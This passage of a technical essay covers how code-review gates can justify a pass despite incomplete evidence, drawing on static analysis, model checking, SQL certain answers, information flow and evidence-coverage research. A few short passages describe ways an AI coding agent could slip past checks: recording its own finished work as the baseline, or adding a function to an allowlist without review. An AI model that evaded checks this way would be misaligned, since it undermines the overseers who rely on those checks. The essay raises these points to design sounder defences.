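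Sonar has recognized this weakness for code written by AI. In an earlier 2026 release of the self-hosted SonarQube Server, the recommended gate for AI code included three conditions on the whole program. Sonar's *Quality gates for AI code* explains that checks on new code would miss any code AI assistants might have written before the team set its starting point. The 2026.5 release replaced that gate. According to Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, all six conditions of the new gate apply to new code, and the aim is to balance protection with speed of development. The change may suit teams that have already checked their old code, but other teams could still have older AI code that the gate does not check.

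When an AI agent writes the change, the team must also make sure the baseline comes from before the agent's work. Some cloud services remove the main branch from the agent's copy of the code, which leaves covgate with nothing to compare against, so covgate has a command that records the starting point. Its documentation warns that running the command just before the check is too late, because it would record the agent's finished work as the baseline. For Jules, Google's coding agent, the suggested solution is to instruct the agent to run the command before every task. An agent that runs it only at the end could accidentally hide its own committed changes from the check. It would be safer for the system that starts the agent to record the baseline.

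### An old warning that became a real bug

The refund example closely resembles a case in shntool, a program for processing audio files. *Continuously Reasoning about Programs using Differential Bayesian Inference* (Heo, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened between versions 3.0.4 and 3.0.5. The program reserves memory when it compares two audio files. The analysis tool Sparrow warned that a number read from a file could make the memory-size calculation overflow, meaning the result would be too large to store correctly.

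In version 3.0.4 this was a false alarm, because the program capped the number at 529,200. Version 3.0.5 let users shift one of the files by a chosen number of seconds, and replaced the fixed cap with one calculated from that choice. The program didn't limit what users could enter, so the new calculation could overflow and the program could reserve the wrong amount of memory. Sparrow gave a warning at the same place in both versions. A team that had correctly dismissed the warning in 3.0.4 and then hidden it as old would have missed the bug in 3.0.5.

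Heo and colleagues measured how often this happens in ten C programs with 26 known bugs in total. Hiding every warning that had already appeared in the previous version reduced the list from 5,628 warnings to 1,178, but it also hid four of the bugs. The warnings for all four had been false alarms in the old version. Three of the bugs were in shntool and the fourth was in `grep`, a text-search program. The sample is too small to give a general rate, and most of the version pairs differed by more than a typical pull request would change. But the result shows that carefully reviewing the old warnings is not enough, since reviewers could have correctly dismissed all four as false alarms.

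Their alternative, Drake, compares the reasoning behind each warning in the two versions. Sparrow reaches a warning through a chain of steps, such as a number passing from a file to a calculation and then to a request for memory. If the chain is the same in both versions, Drake ranks the warning low. The shntool warning acquired a new chain that began with the user's choice of seconds, so Drake gave it more weight. In Drake's more cautious setting, a user could find all 26 bugs by inspecting 299 warnings.

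That figure shows that Drake sets priorities well, but it does not justify a pass. The researchers knew how many bugs there were and could stop counting at the last one, but a developer would not know when to stop. Drake also needs the analysis to trace the new chain. The refund program's call graph is incomplete, so comparing chains would find nothing new about the dangerous call.

### Verification Modulo Versions

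Logozzo and colleagues developed a method that carries over the conditions under which the old program worked, instead of a list of its old warnings. They call it Verification Modulo Versions, or VMV. The conditions concern things outside the program's control, such as its inputs and the values that library functions return. VMV has three steps:

1. Analyse the old version and infer conditions on what it receives from outside.
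2. Insert those conditions into the new version as assumptions.
3. Analyse the new version under the assumptions and report the warnings that remain.

The conditions can be of two kinds. A sufficient condition guarantees that the program never fails. A necessary condition holds in every run that succeeds, so a run that breaks it is certain to fail. Here is an example of a sufficient condition, adapted from the paper. `maybe` stands for a choice that the analysis cannot predict, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false:

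```
OLD                         NEW

y = g()                     y = g()
if maybe:                   y = y - 2
    assert y > 0            if maybe:
                                assert y > 0
```

If `g()` returns a positive number, the old version cannot fail, so y > 0 is sufficient. VMV assumes the same about `g()` in the new version. The new version can still fail, because 1 − 2 is negative, so VMV reports a regression. A baseline that compared only the text of the assertions might hide this warning, since both versions contain `assert y > 0`.

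A second example shows the use of a necessary condition:

```
OLD                         NEW

y = g()                     y = g()
if maybe:                   if y is odd:
    assert y > 0                assert y > 0
else:                       else:
    assert false                assert y > 1
```

The second branch of the old version always fails, so the old version can fail whatever `g()` returns and has no useful sufficient condition. But every successful run must have taken the first branch with a positive y, so y > 0 is a necessary condition. Under that assumption the new version cannot fail, because a positive odd number is greater than 0 and a positive even number is at least 2. VMV therefore removes both warnings, and the new version also fixes a fault in the old one.

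The guarantee follows in two steps. Let e be everything the program receives from outside during a run, and let N be a necessary condition of the old version. By the definition of N,

the old version can succeed with e ⇒ N holds for e.

The analysis of the new version then proves that

N holds for e ⇒ the new version cannot fail with e.

Together these show that the new version cannot fail wherever the old version could succeed. Logozzo and colleagues call this relative correctness, and it does not guarantee that the new version is safe. If `g()` sometimes returns −1, both versions of the second program fail, and VMV hides the warning because no successful run of the old version received −1.

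Real tools can only approximate these conditions. If the inferred necessary condition is too weak, some false alarms remain, but the guarantee for the hidden warnings still holds. An inferred sufficient condition that is too strong can hide real regressions, because the tool then assumes too much. In the extreme case, it infers the condition "false", which no run can satisfy, and so gives no warnings at all. A gate that has to justify a pass should therefore use necessary conditions. Logozzo and colleagues also used them, partly because they are easier to infer.

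VMV still has to match the two versions, but it needs to match much less than a warning baseline does. It ties conditions to function names instead of line numbers. If the old program calls `f()` in two places, and success requires a result above 99 in one and above 101 in the other, VMV carries over the weaker condition, above 99. If a developer renames a method, VMV treats it as new and carries over no conditions for it, so it will probably give extra warnings.

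A function that keeps its name but changes its behaviour is more dangerous. The tool assumes the old condition after every call to the function, without checking that the function's code satisfies it. If an edit to `g()` or an upgrade to its library made it return negative numbers, the tool would still assume y > 0 and could hide the resulting fault. The relative guarantee applies only under the same outside conditions as before, which this change has altered.

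The researchers added VMV to cccheck, a Microsoft tool that checks C# programs. They first tested it on the three largest libraries in ActorFx, an open-source project, using versions about three months apart:

| Library | Warnings without VMV | Warnings with VMV |
|---|---|---|
| ActorLib | 453 | 137 |
| ActorCore | 107 | 37 |
| System.Cloud | 266 | 52 |
| Total | 826 | 226 |

VMV removed 72.6% of the warnings. The researchers then added 153 short specifications to the code, such as statements about which values an object can hold. This took a couple of hours, removed all the remaining warnings and revealed some bugs. On a larger Microsoft code base, with versions three weeks apart, VMV proved 568 more assertions in changed code relative to the old version and removed over half the warnings there. The researchers checked 53 of the remaining warnings by hand. Thirteen correctly identified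 new assumptions in the code, and most of the others came from limits of the tool.

These results measure how much work VMV saves, but not how many of the hidden warnings were real faults shared by both versions, which relative correctness permits. VMV does give a reason for each warning it hides, unlike an ordinary baseline. The team had used an ordinary baseline in cccheck for more than five years and found that it hid too many warnings, including interesting ones. They still recommend offering both, because the ordinary baseline is acceptable when the only aim is to reduce a developer's workload.

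VMV could catch the refund change. Suppose the owners put an assertion before `send_money()` that the permission check has run. The old `refund()` satisfies it whatever the caller has done, so there is no condition on callers to carry over. The new `refund()` fails it if the caller has not checked permission, so the warning remains. This requires the analysis to treat `refund()` as a function that anyone might call. If the analysis considers only the callers on the call graph, it finds the check in `admin_refund()` and removes the warning.

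In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues compare the versions more directly, by combining the two programs into one and looking for cases in which the old version satisfies its assertions and the new one does not. A call to `refund()` by someone without permission is such a case, because the old version rejects the call and the new one pays.

### When a no-new-gaps rule is justified

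A justified rule of this kind works like mathematical induction. The owners establish that the first version is acceptable, then show for each change that if the program was acceptable before, it is acceptable afterwards. The rule supplies only the second part, so the owners must establish the first in another way, such as a full review or tests that do not depend on the evidence with the gaps.

The second part has to cover every way a change can alter the effect of an old gap. The count and list versions do not, because they compare the gaps and ignore the code around them. Years of safe operation do not make up for that. The hidden call to `refund()` may have run thousands of times without harm, but the permission check was inside `refund()` every time. That record is evidence that the old program is safe, but it is very weak evidence about a program without the check.

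Small errors in the comparison also build up. If one merged change in 1,000 makes an old gap dangerous without the gate detecting it, and such changes occur independently, the probability that at least one gets through in 1,000 changes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Owners who rely on the rule for years therefore need to repeat the full review from time to time.

There is a good argument for using the rule even without an accepted baseline. Blocking a change leaves the old version running with all its gaps. If a change repairs a security flaw and demonstrably makes nothing else worse, refusing it because of 30 old gaps would leave customers less safe. But this argument supports only the verdict "no worse than before". It does not justify a first release, or opening the payment program to a million new customers, because the old version was not already running under those conditions. Nor does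 it justify the count and list versions of the rule, which cannot establish that a change makes nothing worse.

The owners of the refund gate could meet both requirements by recording why each old gap is acceptable, as well as where it is. Logozzo and colleagues criticize ordinary baselines for lacking this information. One reason covers the risk of unchecked refunds from all 30 unresolved calls. `refund()` checks permission itself, so it does not matter which of them lead to it. A reviewer can confirm that check by reading the function, without knowing where any of the calls go. The gate then sets the 30 gaps aside while the reason holds, and abstains again when a change affects that reason.

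The spelling correction leaves the reason intact and passes. The refund change removes the check from `refund()`, which the diff shows, so the gate abstains. But the gate has to cover more than one function. A change could defeat the protection without touching `refund()` by making `check_permission()` approve everybody or by letting other code call `send_money()` directly. The recorded reason has to include everything it depends on, and the owners cannot draw up that list from the incomplete call graph alone.

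## Methods from static analysis for narrowing an abstention soundly

A static analysis is sound if its result covers everything a program could do in any run. A sound call graph is an over-approximation: it includes every call that could happen and perhaps some that can't. If it shows no route to `refund()`, the gate's owners can rely on that. A graph in which every function can call every other is sound, but it is useless to the gate because it shows an unchecked route to the payment in every program. To be useful, an analysis must also be precise, meaning its result includes little that cannot happen.

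### How much call graphs leave out

The call graphs that common tools produce are not sound. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these graphs miss in four Java programs: a database, an image toolkit, a compiler and an XML library. The researchers collected public input files, added more by hand to reach code those files had missed, and then used a fuzzer, which generates new inputs by altering old ones. They ran the programs on all these inputs, recorded every call, and looked for the recorded calls in graphs from eight implementations of common algorithms.

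If a recorded call is missing from a graph, the graph is definitely wrong, because the call happened. The table shows results for one tool, OPAL, with two kinds of graph. The first uses only the program's types to work out where a call can go, while the second also tracks which objects can reach each call.

| Program | Types only: recorded calls found | Types only: precision | Object tracking: recorded calls found | Object tracking: precision |
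|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 92.2% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 19.4% |
| Image toolkit | 93.1% | 0.9% | 58.2% | 21.6% |
| Compiler | 95.1% | 0.2% | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| XML library | 93.5% | 0.7% | 33.8% | 21.0% |

Precision here is the share of calls in the graph that occurred in at least one run, so true precision may be higher. Across all tools that track objects, the graphs contained between 30% and 91% of the recorded calls.

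With the XML library, a single call caused most of the omissions. The test program used it to create an object whose class was named in a setting, much as the payment program chooses functions by name. None of the object-tracking tools could resolve that name to a class, so their graphs contained none of the library's core methods. A gate that searched such a graph for a dangerous route through the library would find none, even if one existed.

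A graph's size doesn't show how many calls it misses. For the compiler, the tool Doop produced a graph with about 2,500 more calls than OPAL's but found only 37% of the recorded calls, compared with OPAL's 64%.

Tools seldom warn their users about missing calls. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, built a system that adds such warnings to three tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot. They ran a large set of Java programs and found 1,459 cases in which a call had happened but was missing from a tool's graph. For each case it examined, an AI agent proposed which pattern in the program had defeated the tool and which lines of the tool were responsible. The system accepted the explanation only if three checks agreed:

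- Monitoring code detected the pattern in the running program.
- A small test program reproduced the missing call.
- A warning inserted at the suspected lines of the tool went off.

The agents explained 151 cases in this way, and a manual audit confirmed all of them. The system matched another 1,227 to explanations it already had. When the researchers analysed 100 of those from scratch, they found the same cause for 86.

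The researchers then tested whether warnings learned from some programs would work on others. They estimated that the warnings would cover 74% of the missing calls in new programs for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. In a direct test on eight new programs, the modified tools flagged 23 of the 29 causes. Variety in the training programs mattered a lot, since explanations learned only from small demonstration programs matched 2.9% of the missing calls in real programs.

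A warning of this kind is a good reason for a gate to abstain, but a lack of warnings doesn't justify a pass, because about a fifth of the causes went unflagged. The refund gate's owners should also ask where their figure of 30 unresolved calls comes from, because the true number is higher if their tool drops some calls without reporting them.

### Soundiness

Tool designers usually know what their tools leave out. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, says its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not make deliberately unsound choices. A designer could treat a difficult language feature soundly by assuming that it can do anything, but the results would usually be too imprecise to use and often too large to compute.

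A typical tool therefore covers every possibility for ordinary features and ignores some possibilities for a few difficult ones. For example, JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, and a tool may assume that `eval` does nothing unless the tool can work out the text in advance. The manifesto calls such analyses "soundy" and asks researchers to state what their analyses omit and measure how much the omissions matter. It adds that calling an analysis sound except for certain features helps nobody if almost every real program uses those features.

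The manifesto also argues that many uses, including code editors, bug detectors and security analyses, do not need soundness. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for faults, such as Infer. But a gate that passes a change because the analysis found no dangerous route relies on the analysis having missed none.

A stated list of omissions is still useful to such a gate, which can search the source code for the listed features and abstain wherever the program uses one. The gate then depends on the list being complete, but it no longer treats a known omission as evidence of safety.

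### Pruning a call graph with machine learning

Some researchers have tried to make call graphs more precise by training a model to prune them, that is, to delete calls that cannot happen. Pruning might appeal to a gate's owners because a graph with fewer calls shows fewer dangerous routes.

Rafieian, Birsan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Call Graph Pruning Really Effective?*, found a serious fault in the training data. Earlier studies had labelled a call as impossible if it did not occur in the recorded runs. The researchers checked 348 of these calls by hand and found that 313 could happen.

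The bad labels made pruning look much better than it was. With the old labels, a tool called cgPruner seemed to raise the precision of the graphs from 54% to 67%. When the researchers used only labels they had verified, precision was 97% before pruning and 96% afterwards.

They then built a new dataset from the four programs that Helm and colleagues had studied, and they tested five kinds of model. The largest gain in precision was from 80% to 89%, but the share of real calls in the graph fell from 84% to 72%, and any of the lost calls could lead to an unchecked refund.

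Pruning can also be circular. cgPruner scores each call using 11 features that it computes from the call graph, such as how many calls lead to the calling function. If the graph is missing calls, these features can be wrong. It is safer to use the scores to decide which calls to inspect first than to use them to remove calls.

### Letting an unknown call go anywhere that trusted facts allow

A sound relevance test starts with every possible destination for an unresolved call and excludes only those that trusted facts rule out. The result is an over-approximation of where the call can go. The refund gate's circular test instead treated an unresolved call as if it went nowhere.

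Types can rule out some of the unresolved calls. Suppose the payment program's compiler checks types, and each unresolved call uses a name to look up a function in a table. Each table holds functions that accept one type of value, such as a date, a customer or an order. `refund()` accepts an order, so the compiler will not allow it in a table for dates or customers. Of the 30 unresolved calls, 26 use tables for other types and cannot call `refund()`, whatever name the program reads. The other 4 use tables for orders, so the gate has to treat each of them as a possible call to `refund()`.

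The owners do not have to trace where the other 26 calls lead, because every route to `refund()` must end in a direct call to it. That call is either resolved, in which case it appears in the graph, or one of the 4.

A developer now reads the code and settings behind those 4 calls. Three of them only produce reports, and the fourth can call `refund()`. With an arrow for that call added to the graph, the gate can evaluate both changes. It passes the spelling correction, because `refund()` still checks permission in that version. It fails the refund change, because the graph shows a route to the payment without a check.

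This reasoning does not rely on the missing information, so it is not circular. Because the compiler's restriction holds for every name the program might read, an error about the names cannot make a dangerous call look harmless.

The method still relies on the compiler, and on the analysis tool to report every call it cannot resolve. It also assumes that the program contains no unchecked casts, which some languages allow. An unchecked cast treats a value as a different type without checking whether the value fits. One such cast could put `refund()` in the table for dates. The owners can search the source code for casts without using the call graph, but they have to include the libraries the program uses. If they find a cast that could affect a table, they have to put the calls that use that table back on the list.

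A tool may also be unsound even if its method is sound in theory. Helm and colleagues found that the type-based graphs from OPAL and WALA still missed between 5% and 17% of the recorded calls. Owners should therefore test an over-approximation against recorded runs. If even one recorded call is missing from the graph, the graph is unsound, though finding none missing would not prove it sound.

If the trusted facts exclude nothing, the gate will keep abstaining. This would happen if the payment program kept all its functions in one table, or if its language did not check types. Someone would then have to inspect all 30 calls, and any they could not settle would continue to block changes.

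Rewriting the program sometimes helps. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei gave a coding agent their reports on 47 missing calls and asked it to remove the patterns that had caused them. It succeeded in 30 cases, meaning that the call was no longer missing and the program still passed newly written tests. In one program, the agent replaced a connection object chosen by name with one created explicitly, which restored 31 calls to the graph. The other 17 cases involved features that the agent could not safely replace, or behaviour that nobody could determine without running the program.

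### Checking every way to fill the gap

A gate can sometimes reach a verdict without determining where any unresolved call goes. It checks every completion, meaning every complete program that the incomplete graph could describe, and passes the change only if all are safe. Song's data-centre program can work this way when the first site alone can meet the demand.

Researchers developed this idea for model checking, which automatically explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. Large systems can have too many states to explore. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), gave facts about the unexplored states a third value, "unknown". They combined the values with these rules:

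| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If A is false, "A and B" is false whatever B is. Bruns and Godefroid proved that whenever this kind of reasoning gives a true or false answer for an incomplete model, the answer also holds for the complete system.

The proof requires the model to mark where information is missing. In its construction, every unexplored step leads to a special state in which every fact is unknown. The refund gate's call graph has no such marks, so a checker would treat the unresolved calls as having no targets.

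Once a model marks which facts are unknown, an ordinary checker can check a property in two runs, as Bruns and Godefroid showed in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000). They first rewrite the property so that making a fact true can never make the property false. The pessimistic run then treats every unknown fact as false, and the optimistic run treats them all as true. The property holds if the pessimistic run succeeds and fails if the optimistic run fails. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

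For the refund gate, the property is that nobody receives money without a permission check. The unknown facts are statements such as "this call does not lead to `refund()`", so the pessimistic run assumes that all 30 calls lead there. Suppose that none of the functions making those calls checks permission:

| Where the unresolved calls lead | Spelling correction | Refund change |
|---|---|---|
| None leads to `refund()` | Safe | Safe |
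| At least one leads to `refund()` | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gate's verdict | Pass | Abstain |

The spelling correction passes without anyone inspecting a call, because `refund()` still checks permission itself. Each of the 30 possible calls to `refund()` may be present or absent, which gives 2^30 combinations. The pessimistic run covers them all, because an extra call can create an unsafe route but cannot remove one.

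The rules in the first table can produce unnecessary abstentions. For example, if p is unknown, they give "unknown" for "p or not p", which is true whether p is true or false. Bruns and Godefroid therefore define a more thorough check that returns "unknown" only if some completions satisfy the property and others violate it. For CTL, a common language for properties of a system over time, the ordinary check takes time proportional to the length of the property, while the thorough one can take exponential time. The thorough check may still be practical for a gate with a short property.

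Database researchers use the same idea to answer questions from incomplete tables. In *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, Libkin (2015) treats an incomplete database as the set of all complete databases it could represent. An answer is certain if it holds in every one.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does not work this way. Suppose one table lists refunds for orders 1, 2 and 3. A second table holds two approvals, one for order 1 and one whose order number is missing. A gate asks SQL which refunded orders are not in the table of approvals:

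```
select order_id from refunds
where order_id not in (select order_id from approvals)
```

The query returns nothing because a single missing value in the second table empties the result. A gate that passes when the list is empty would therefore pass. But it should fail, because the missing number can match only one order, so at least one of the refunds for orders 2 and 3 is unapproved whatever that number is.

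Libkin shows that a small change to SQL's method can give such a gate the guarantee it needs. The revised method sorts answers into certainly true, certainly false and unknown. In the refund example, it should not report that order 2 or order 3 certainly has an approval.

Checking every completion is safe only if the real program, or the real database, is among the completions. A lost row can break this condition because, unlike a missing order number, it leaves no visible blank in the table. The spelling correction's pass also depends on no unresolved call being able to go straight to `send_money()`. Otherwise, some completions would pay without a check even before the refund change. The owners need a trusted fact that rules this out, such as a compiler rule that only `refund()` may call `send_money()`.

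When the completions disagree, as they do for the refund change, further analysis of the same graph cannot settle the question, so the gate will abstain until somebody supplies new information or changes the program. The checker can still show where to look. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues) describes checkers that return "maybe" together with a behaviour that might violate the property. For the refund change, that behaviour would be a route to the payment through one of the unresolved calls.

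### Enforcing an assumption while the program runs

Owners can also make an assumption about an unresolved call and have the program enforce it. Suppose they assume that the dangerous call goes only to reporting functions. They record those functions in a list and add a check before the call:

```
f = lookup(name)
if f not in report_functions:
    stop("function not on the list")
f(order)
```

The gate then analyses the program as if the call could reach only the functions on the list. If the other 29 calls have similar checks, and no listed function leads to an unchecked refund, the gate can pass the refund change. Two statements support the pass:

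- If the calls reach only listed functions, nobody receives an unchecked refund.
- If a call is about to reach any other function, the program stops first.

Together they rule out an unchecked refund even if the owners' assumption was wrong. The list can therefore safely come from untrusted evidence. For example, an AI agent could draw it up from the faulty call graph. If the agent leaves out a function that the program needs, the program will stop when it tries to call that function, which delays work but does not send any money. If the agent includes `refund()`, the gate's analysis will find the unchecked route and fail the change.

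TamiFlex, a 2011 research tool for Java, works in a similar way. It records which functions a program chooses by name during test runs and gives the record to a static analysis. It can also insert checks that warn when a later run departs from the record. A warning alone would not be enough for the refund gate, because the program must stop before it pays. Verification Modulo Versions also relies on assumptions from an earlier version, but it doesn't enforce them while the program runs.

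In the payment program, the simplest check of this kind is the permission check inside `refund()`, which needs no lists. The developer could also add the check to `admin_refund()` for convenience, while keeping it in `refund()`.

The method relies on the check running before every call it is meant to cover, and on nobody changing the check or the list without a new analysis. An agent that can add `refund()` to the list without review can defeat the protection, so the gate has to treat the list as part of the program.

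Some assumptions cannot be checked in time. A payment program cannot confirm, before it sends a refund, that the customer will not dispute it next month. In other systems, such as an aircraft in flight, stopping is dangerous. If the gate's verdict depends on an assumption of either kind, the gate must keep abstaining unless the owners find another reason to pass the change.

### Checking what a pass depends on

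Static analysis can also examine the gate's own code. Information-flow analysis traces which of a program's inputs can affect which outputs. The owners label each input as trusted (high-integrity) or untrusted (low-integrity). The analysis tracks these labels through the code and rejects the gate if untrusted data can affect a pass.

Here is a gate that fails the check. It uses the circular relevance test, and the owners have labelled the call graph as low-integrity:

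```
1  gaps = unresolved_calls(graph)
2  relevant = gaps_with_route_to_refund(graph, gaps)
3  if relevant is empty:
4      return PASS
5  return ABSTAIN
```

The values on lines 1 and 2 come from the call graph, so they are low-integrity too. `PASS` on line 4 is a fixed word that contains nothing from the graph, so an analysis that followed only copied data would accept it. But the condition on line 3 determines whether line 4 runs, so a missing arrow in the graph can still turn an abstention into a pass. This is called an implicit flow. To catch it, the analysis gives everything inside an if-statement the label of its condition. The pass on line 4 then becomes low-integrity, and the analysis rejects the gate before the gate judges any changes.

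Applied strictly, this check would also reject some good gates. Suppose a gate abstains whenever an untrusted tool gives a warning. Its passes then depend on that tool giving no warning, although the asymmetry rule allows untrusted evidence to add abstentions. The owners can solve this by dividing the gate in two. Let T be the trusted evidence and U the untrusted evidence. The gate must satisfy

gate passes with T and U ⇒ trusted part passes with T alone.

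The owners apply the strict check to the trusted part. The other part may use U only to turn a pass into an abstention.

Every gate has to read the proposed change, which is untrusted. Researchers who study secrecy face a similar difficulty. A login page must tell a visitor whether a password is correct, which reveals a little about the secret password. These researchers call such a deliberate release declassification. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification. A system meets it if an attacker who can alter parts of the system learns no more than one who can only watch, so altering the system must not let an attacker extract extra secrets by, for instance, causing a release that would not otherwise happen.

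A pass resembles a declassification because it is a deliberate exception to a rule that keeps untrusted code out. By analogy, a change may supply the material the gate judges, but it must not control which checks run or what counts as passing them. GitHub Next's Canary meets this condition. However, Zdancewic and Myers studied how to keep secrets and did not prove anything about safety gates.

Information-flow analysis relies on the owners' labels, so it will accept the circular gate if they label the call graph as high-integrity. It also cannot show that a gate is any good. A gate consisting only of `return PASS` would satisfy the check, because its verdict depends on no data. The check is useful for rejecting bad relevance tests, but the owners need another reason to believe that the remaining evidence is adequate.

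If all the evidence about a gap is low-integrity, no relevance test can both clear the gap and satisfy the check. The gate will then abstain permanently unless the owners find independent evidence or someone they trust examines the gap and vouches for the result.

### GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub uses labels of this kind to control what AI agents read. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the system, which is part of a service for running agents on projects. It gives every issue, comment and pull request a level based mainly on its author's standing:

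| Level | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from users with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

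A project sets a minimum trust level for each agent's task, and a filter removes any content below that level before the agent sees it. An agent that edits code might read only merged content, while one that sorts incoming bug reports needs a lower minimum.

A maintainer can raise an item to "approved" by adding a particular label or, if the project allows it, an emoji reaction. By default, a reaction counts only if it comes from an account at the approved level, according to GitHub's documentation. Disapproval overrides approval, and nobody can raise content from a blocked user.

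These levels record who wrote or accepted something, but the refund gate needs complete evidence, and a trusted author can still produce incomplete evidence. The payment program's code is on the main branch and so has the highest level, yet it contains 30 calls that the analysis cannot resolve. The levels can also be wrong about the author. GitHub acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments still count as approved.

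The filter removes warnings as well as false assurances. Suppose a new user comments that the refund change leaves a route to the payment without a permission check. An agent whose minimum level is "approved" will never see the comment, and may pass a change it would otherwise have held. The filter logs every item it removes, so the owners could avoid this by having the gate hold any change with a removed comment until a person has read the comment. An untrusted comment could then delay a change but never help it pass, as the asymmetry rule requires.

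## Methods from anomaly detection for judging missing evidence

Anomaly detection compares what happened with what should have happened and flags the differences. Some detectors learn what to expect from past data. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies detectors that build a model of normal network traffic and treat departures from it as possible attacks. Other detectors use a fixed expectation, such as a list of the records that every refund must produce.

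Under the asymmetry rule, an anomaly is a good reason to examine a case more closely, even if the detector is poor, but a normal-looking record is a weak reason to dismiss a gap. Suppose the payment program logs every permission check and usually makes about 5,000 refunds a month. If refunds occur independently, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about √5,000, or 71. If the log contains 4,988 checks one month, the count is only 12 below average, so a detector trained on earlier months finds nothing unusual.

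The detector would give the same result whether the program made 4,988 refunds and checked them all, or made 5,000 and failed to check 12. A "normal" result is therefore almost no evidence about whether any checks are missing. Examining the surviving entries more closely would help only if they resemble the missing ones, which is a strong assumption, as Rubin's condition for ignoring missing data shows. The owners need to use something other than the log to work out what checks to expect.

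### Listing the records that should exist

An inventory of the records that should exist provides such an expectation. Jeon's repaired release gate had a simple one, because the same checks should run on every build. An inventory is harder to draw up when the expected records depend on what happened. For example, a refused refund produces no payment record, so the absence of a payment record may be correct or may mean that evidence is missing.

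Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, set out a model for such cases. It assesses, after an action, whether a reviewer has all the records that the action should have produced. The assessor first fixes eight things, which the refund example can illustrate:

| Item | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Refund order 71 |
| Candidate | The exact payment instruction, with the amount and account |
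| Attempt | The first try at sending that instruction |
| Boundary | The payment program, its log and the bank |
| Stage horizon | From the request to the bank's final result |
| Record rules | Which events require which records, from whom and by when |
| Verifier | The owners' audit program |
| Cutoff | Noon on Friday |

When an event occurs, the rules create an obligation to supply a certain kind of record. For example, sending the payment instruction might oblige the bank to supply a final result by Thursday. The obligation exists whether or not the bank produces that record, so the inventory still lists the record when it is missing.

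The assessment has three possible results:

| Result | What the assessor must establish |
|---|---|
| `INCOMPLETE` | At least one record is due, and the verifier does not have it |
| `COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE` | What happened, the full list of records due, and a valid record for each |
| `UNKNOWN` | Neither of the above can be established |

One proven gap makes the result `INCOMPLETE`, even if other questions remain open. A search that finds nothing proves a gap only if the assessor has grounds to believe that it covered every place where the verifier might hold the record. Without those grounds, the result is `UNKNOWN`.

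Wu and Zhang give an example, with an invented timeline, of a request to disable an automated account. Four records are due if the system refuses the request, and seven are due if it carries the request out, including a status report and a final result. In their main case, the system sends the command at time 7 and the final result is due by time 30. At time 31 the verifier has only six of the seven records, so it returns `INCOMPLETE`. One of the six is a status report with the outcome "unknown", which meets the obligation to report the status but cannot replace the final result.

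The final result arrives at time 40, and a new assessment at time 41 returns `COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE`. The earlier assessment remains correct for its cutoff. The missed deadline stays in the report because, although the source created the record at time 25, the deadline applied to when the verifier received it.

### When nobody knows which records were due

Cases are hardest when the assessor does not know what happened. Suppose a refused refund requires a request and a decision, while an approved one also requires a payment record and a result from the bank. For one order, the audit program finds a request, a decision refusing the refund and another approving it, but no payment record or result from the bank.

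The program has every record it needs if it relies on the refusal, but is missing two if it relies on the approval. Wu and Zhang do not allow the assessor to choose the account that requires the fewest records, or to infer from the missing payment record that no payment took place. The result is `UNKNOWN` until other evidence settles which decision took effect.

Without that ban, losing more records could make the evidence look more complete. The refund gate's circular relevance test had the same flaw, because it treated calls with unknown destinations as if they had no destination.

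The model's guarantees depend heavily on its scope. Complete records for one attempt do not cover a second attempt that the assessor did not know about. To cover all attempts, the assessor needs a reliable list of them. A set of rules that omits an important stage can also produce a complete result, because no rule requires the record of that stage.

A gate should treat `COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE` as only one condition for a pass, because it does not mean that the records are true or that the action was safe. Wu and Zhang tested the model on constructed cases in which they stipulated that the inventory was complete. A team with a real system would have to establish that its inventory is complete, which is probably most of the work.

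### What deleted records can change

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses a related method for systems in which several AI agents share information. It asks whether a run of the system broke a particular rule. The evidence for each question forms a bundle with four parts:

- the records themselves
- their provenance, meaning which source produced each record and which operation it concerns
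- the rules and the relevant facts about the task
- a statement of completeness, such as that a log covers every report the agents considered

The verdict is "supported" if every run consistent with the bundle breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. This resembles checking every way to complete a partial call graph. Wu and Zhang's inventory identifies which records are due, while Han's bundle is used to determine what the available records can prove.

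Han's method never treats a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. Removing records from a bundle E to get a smaller bundle E′ can therefore only leave more runs possible:

runs consistent with E ⊆ runs consistent with E′.

If every run in the larger set breaks the rule, so does every run in the smaller set. Deleting records can therefore change a definite verdict to "unknown" but cannot reverse it. For a gate, lost records could delay a change but could not turn a failure into a pass.

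The guarantee holds only if the statement of completeness is narrowed whenever records are removed. Suppose a log shows 12 refunds without a permission check, and the bundle includes a statement that the log covers all refunds. If somebody deletes those 12 entries but leaves the statement unchanged, the gate will conclude that every refund had a check. Han's proof excludes this kind of deletion, but a real gate needs a way to detect it, so the statement of completeness needs independent support, such as a count of refunds from outside the log.

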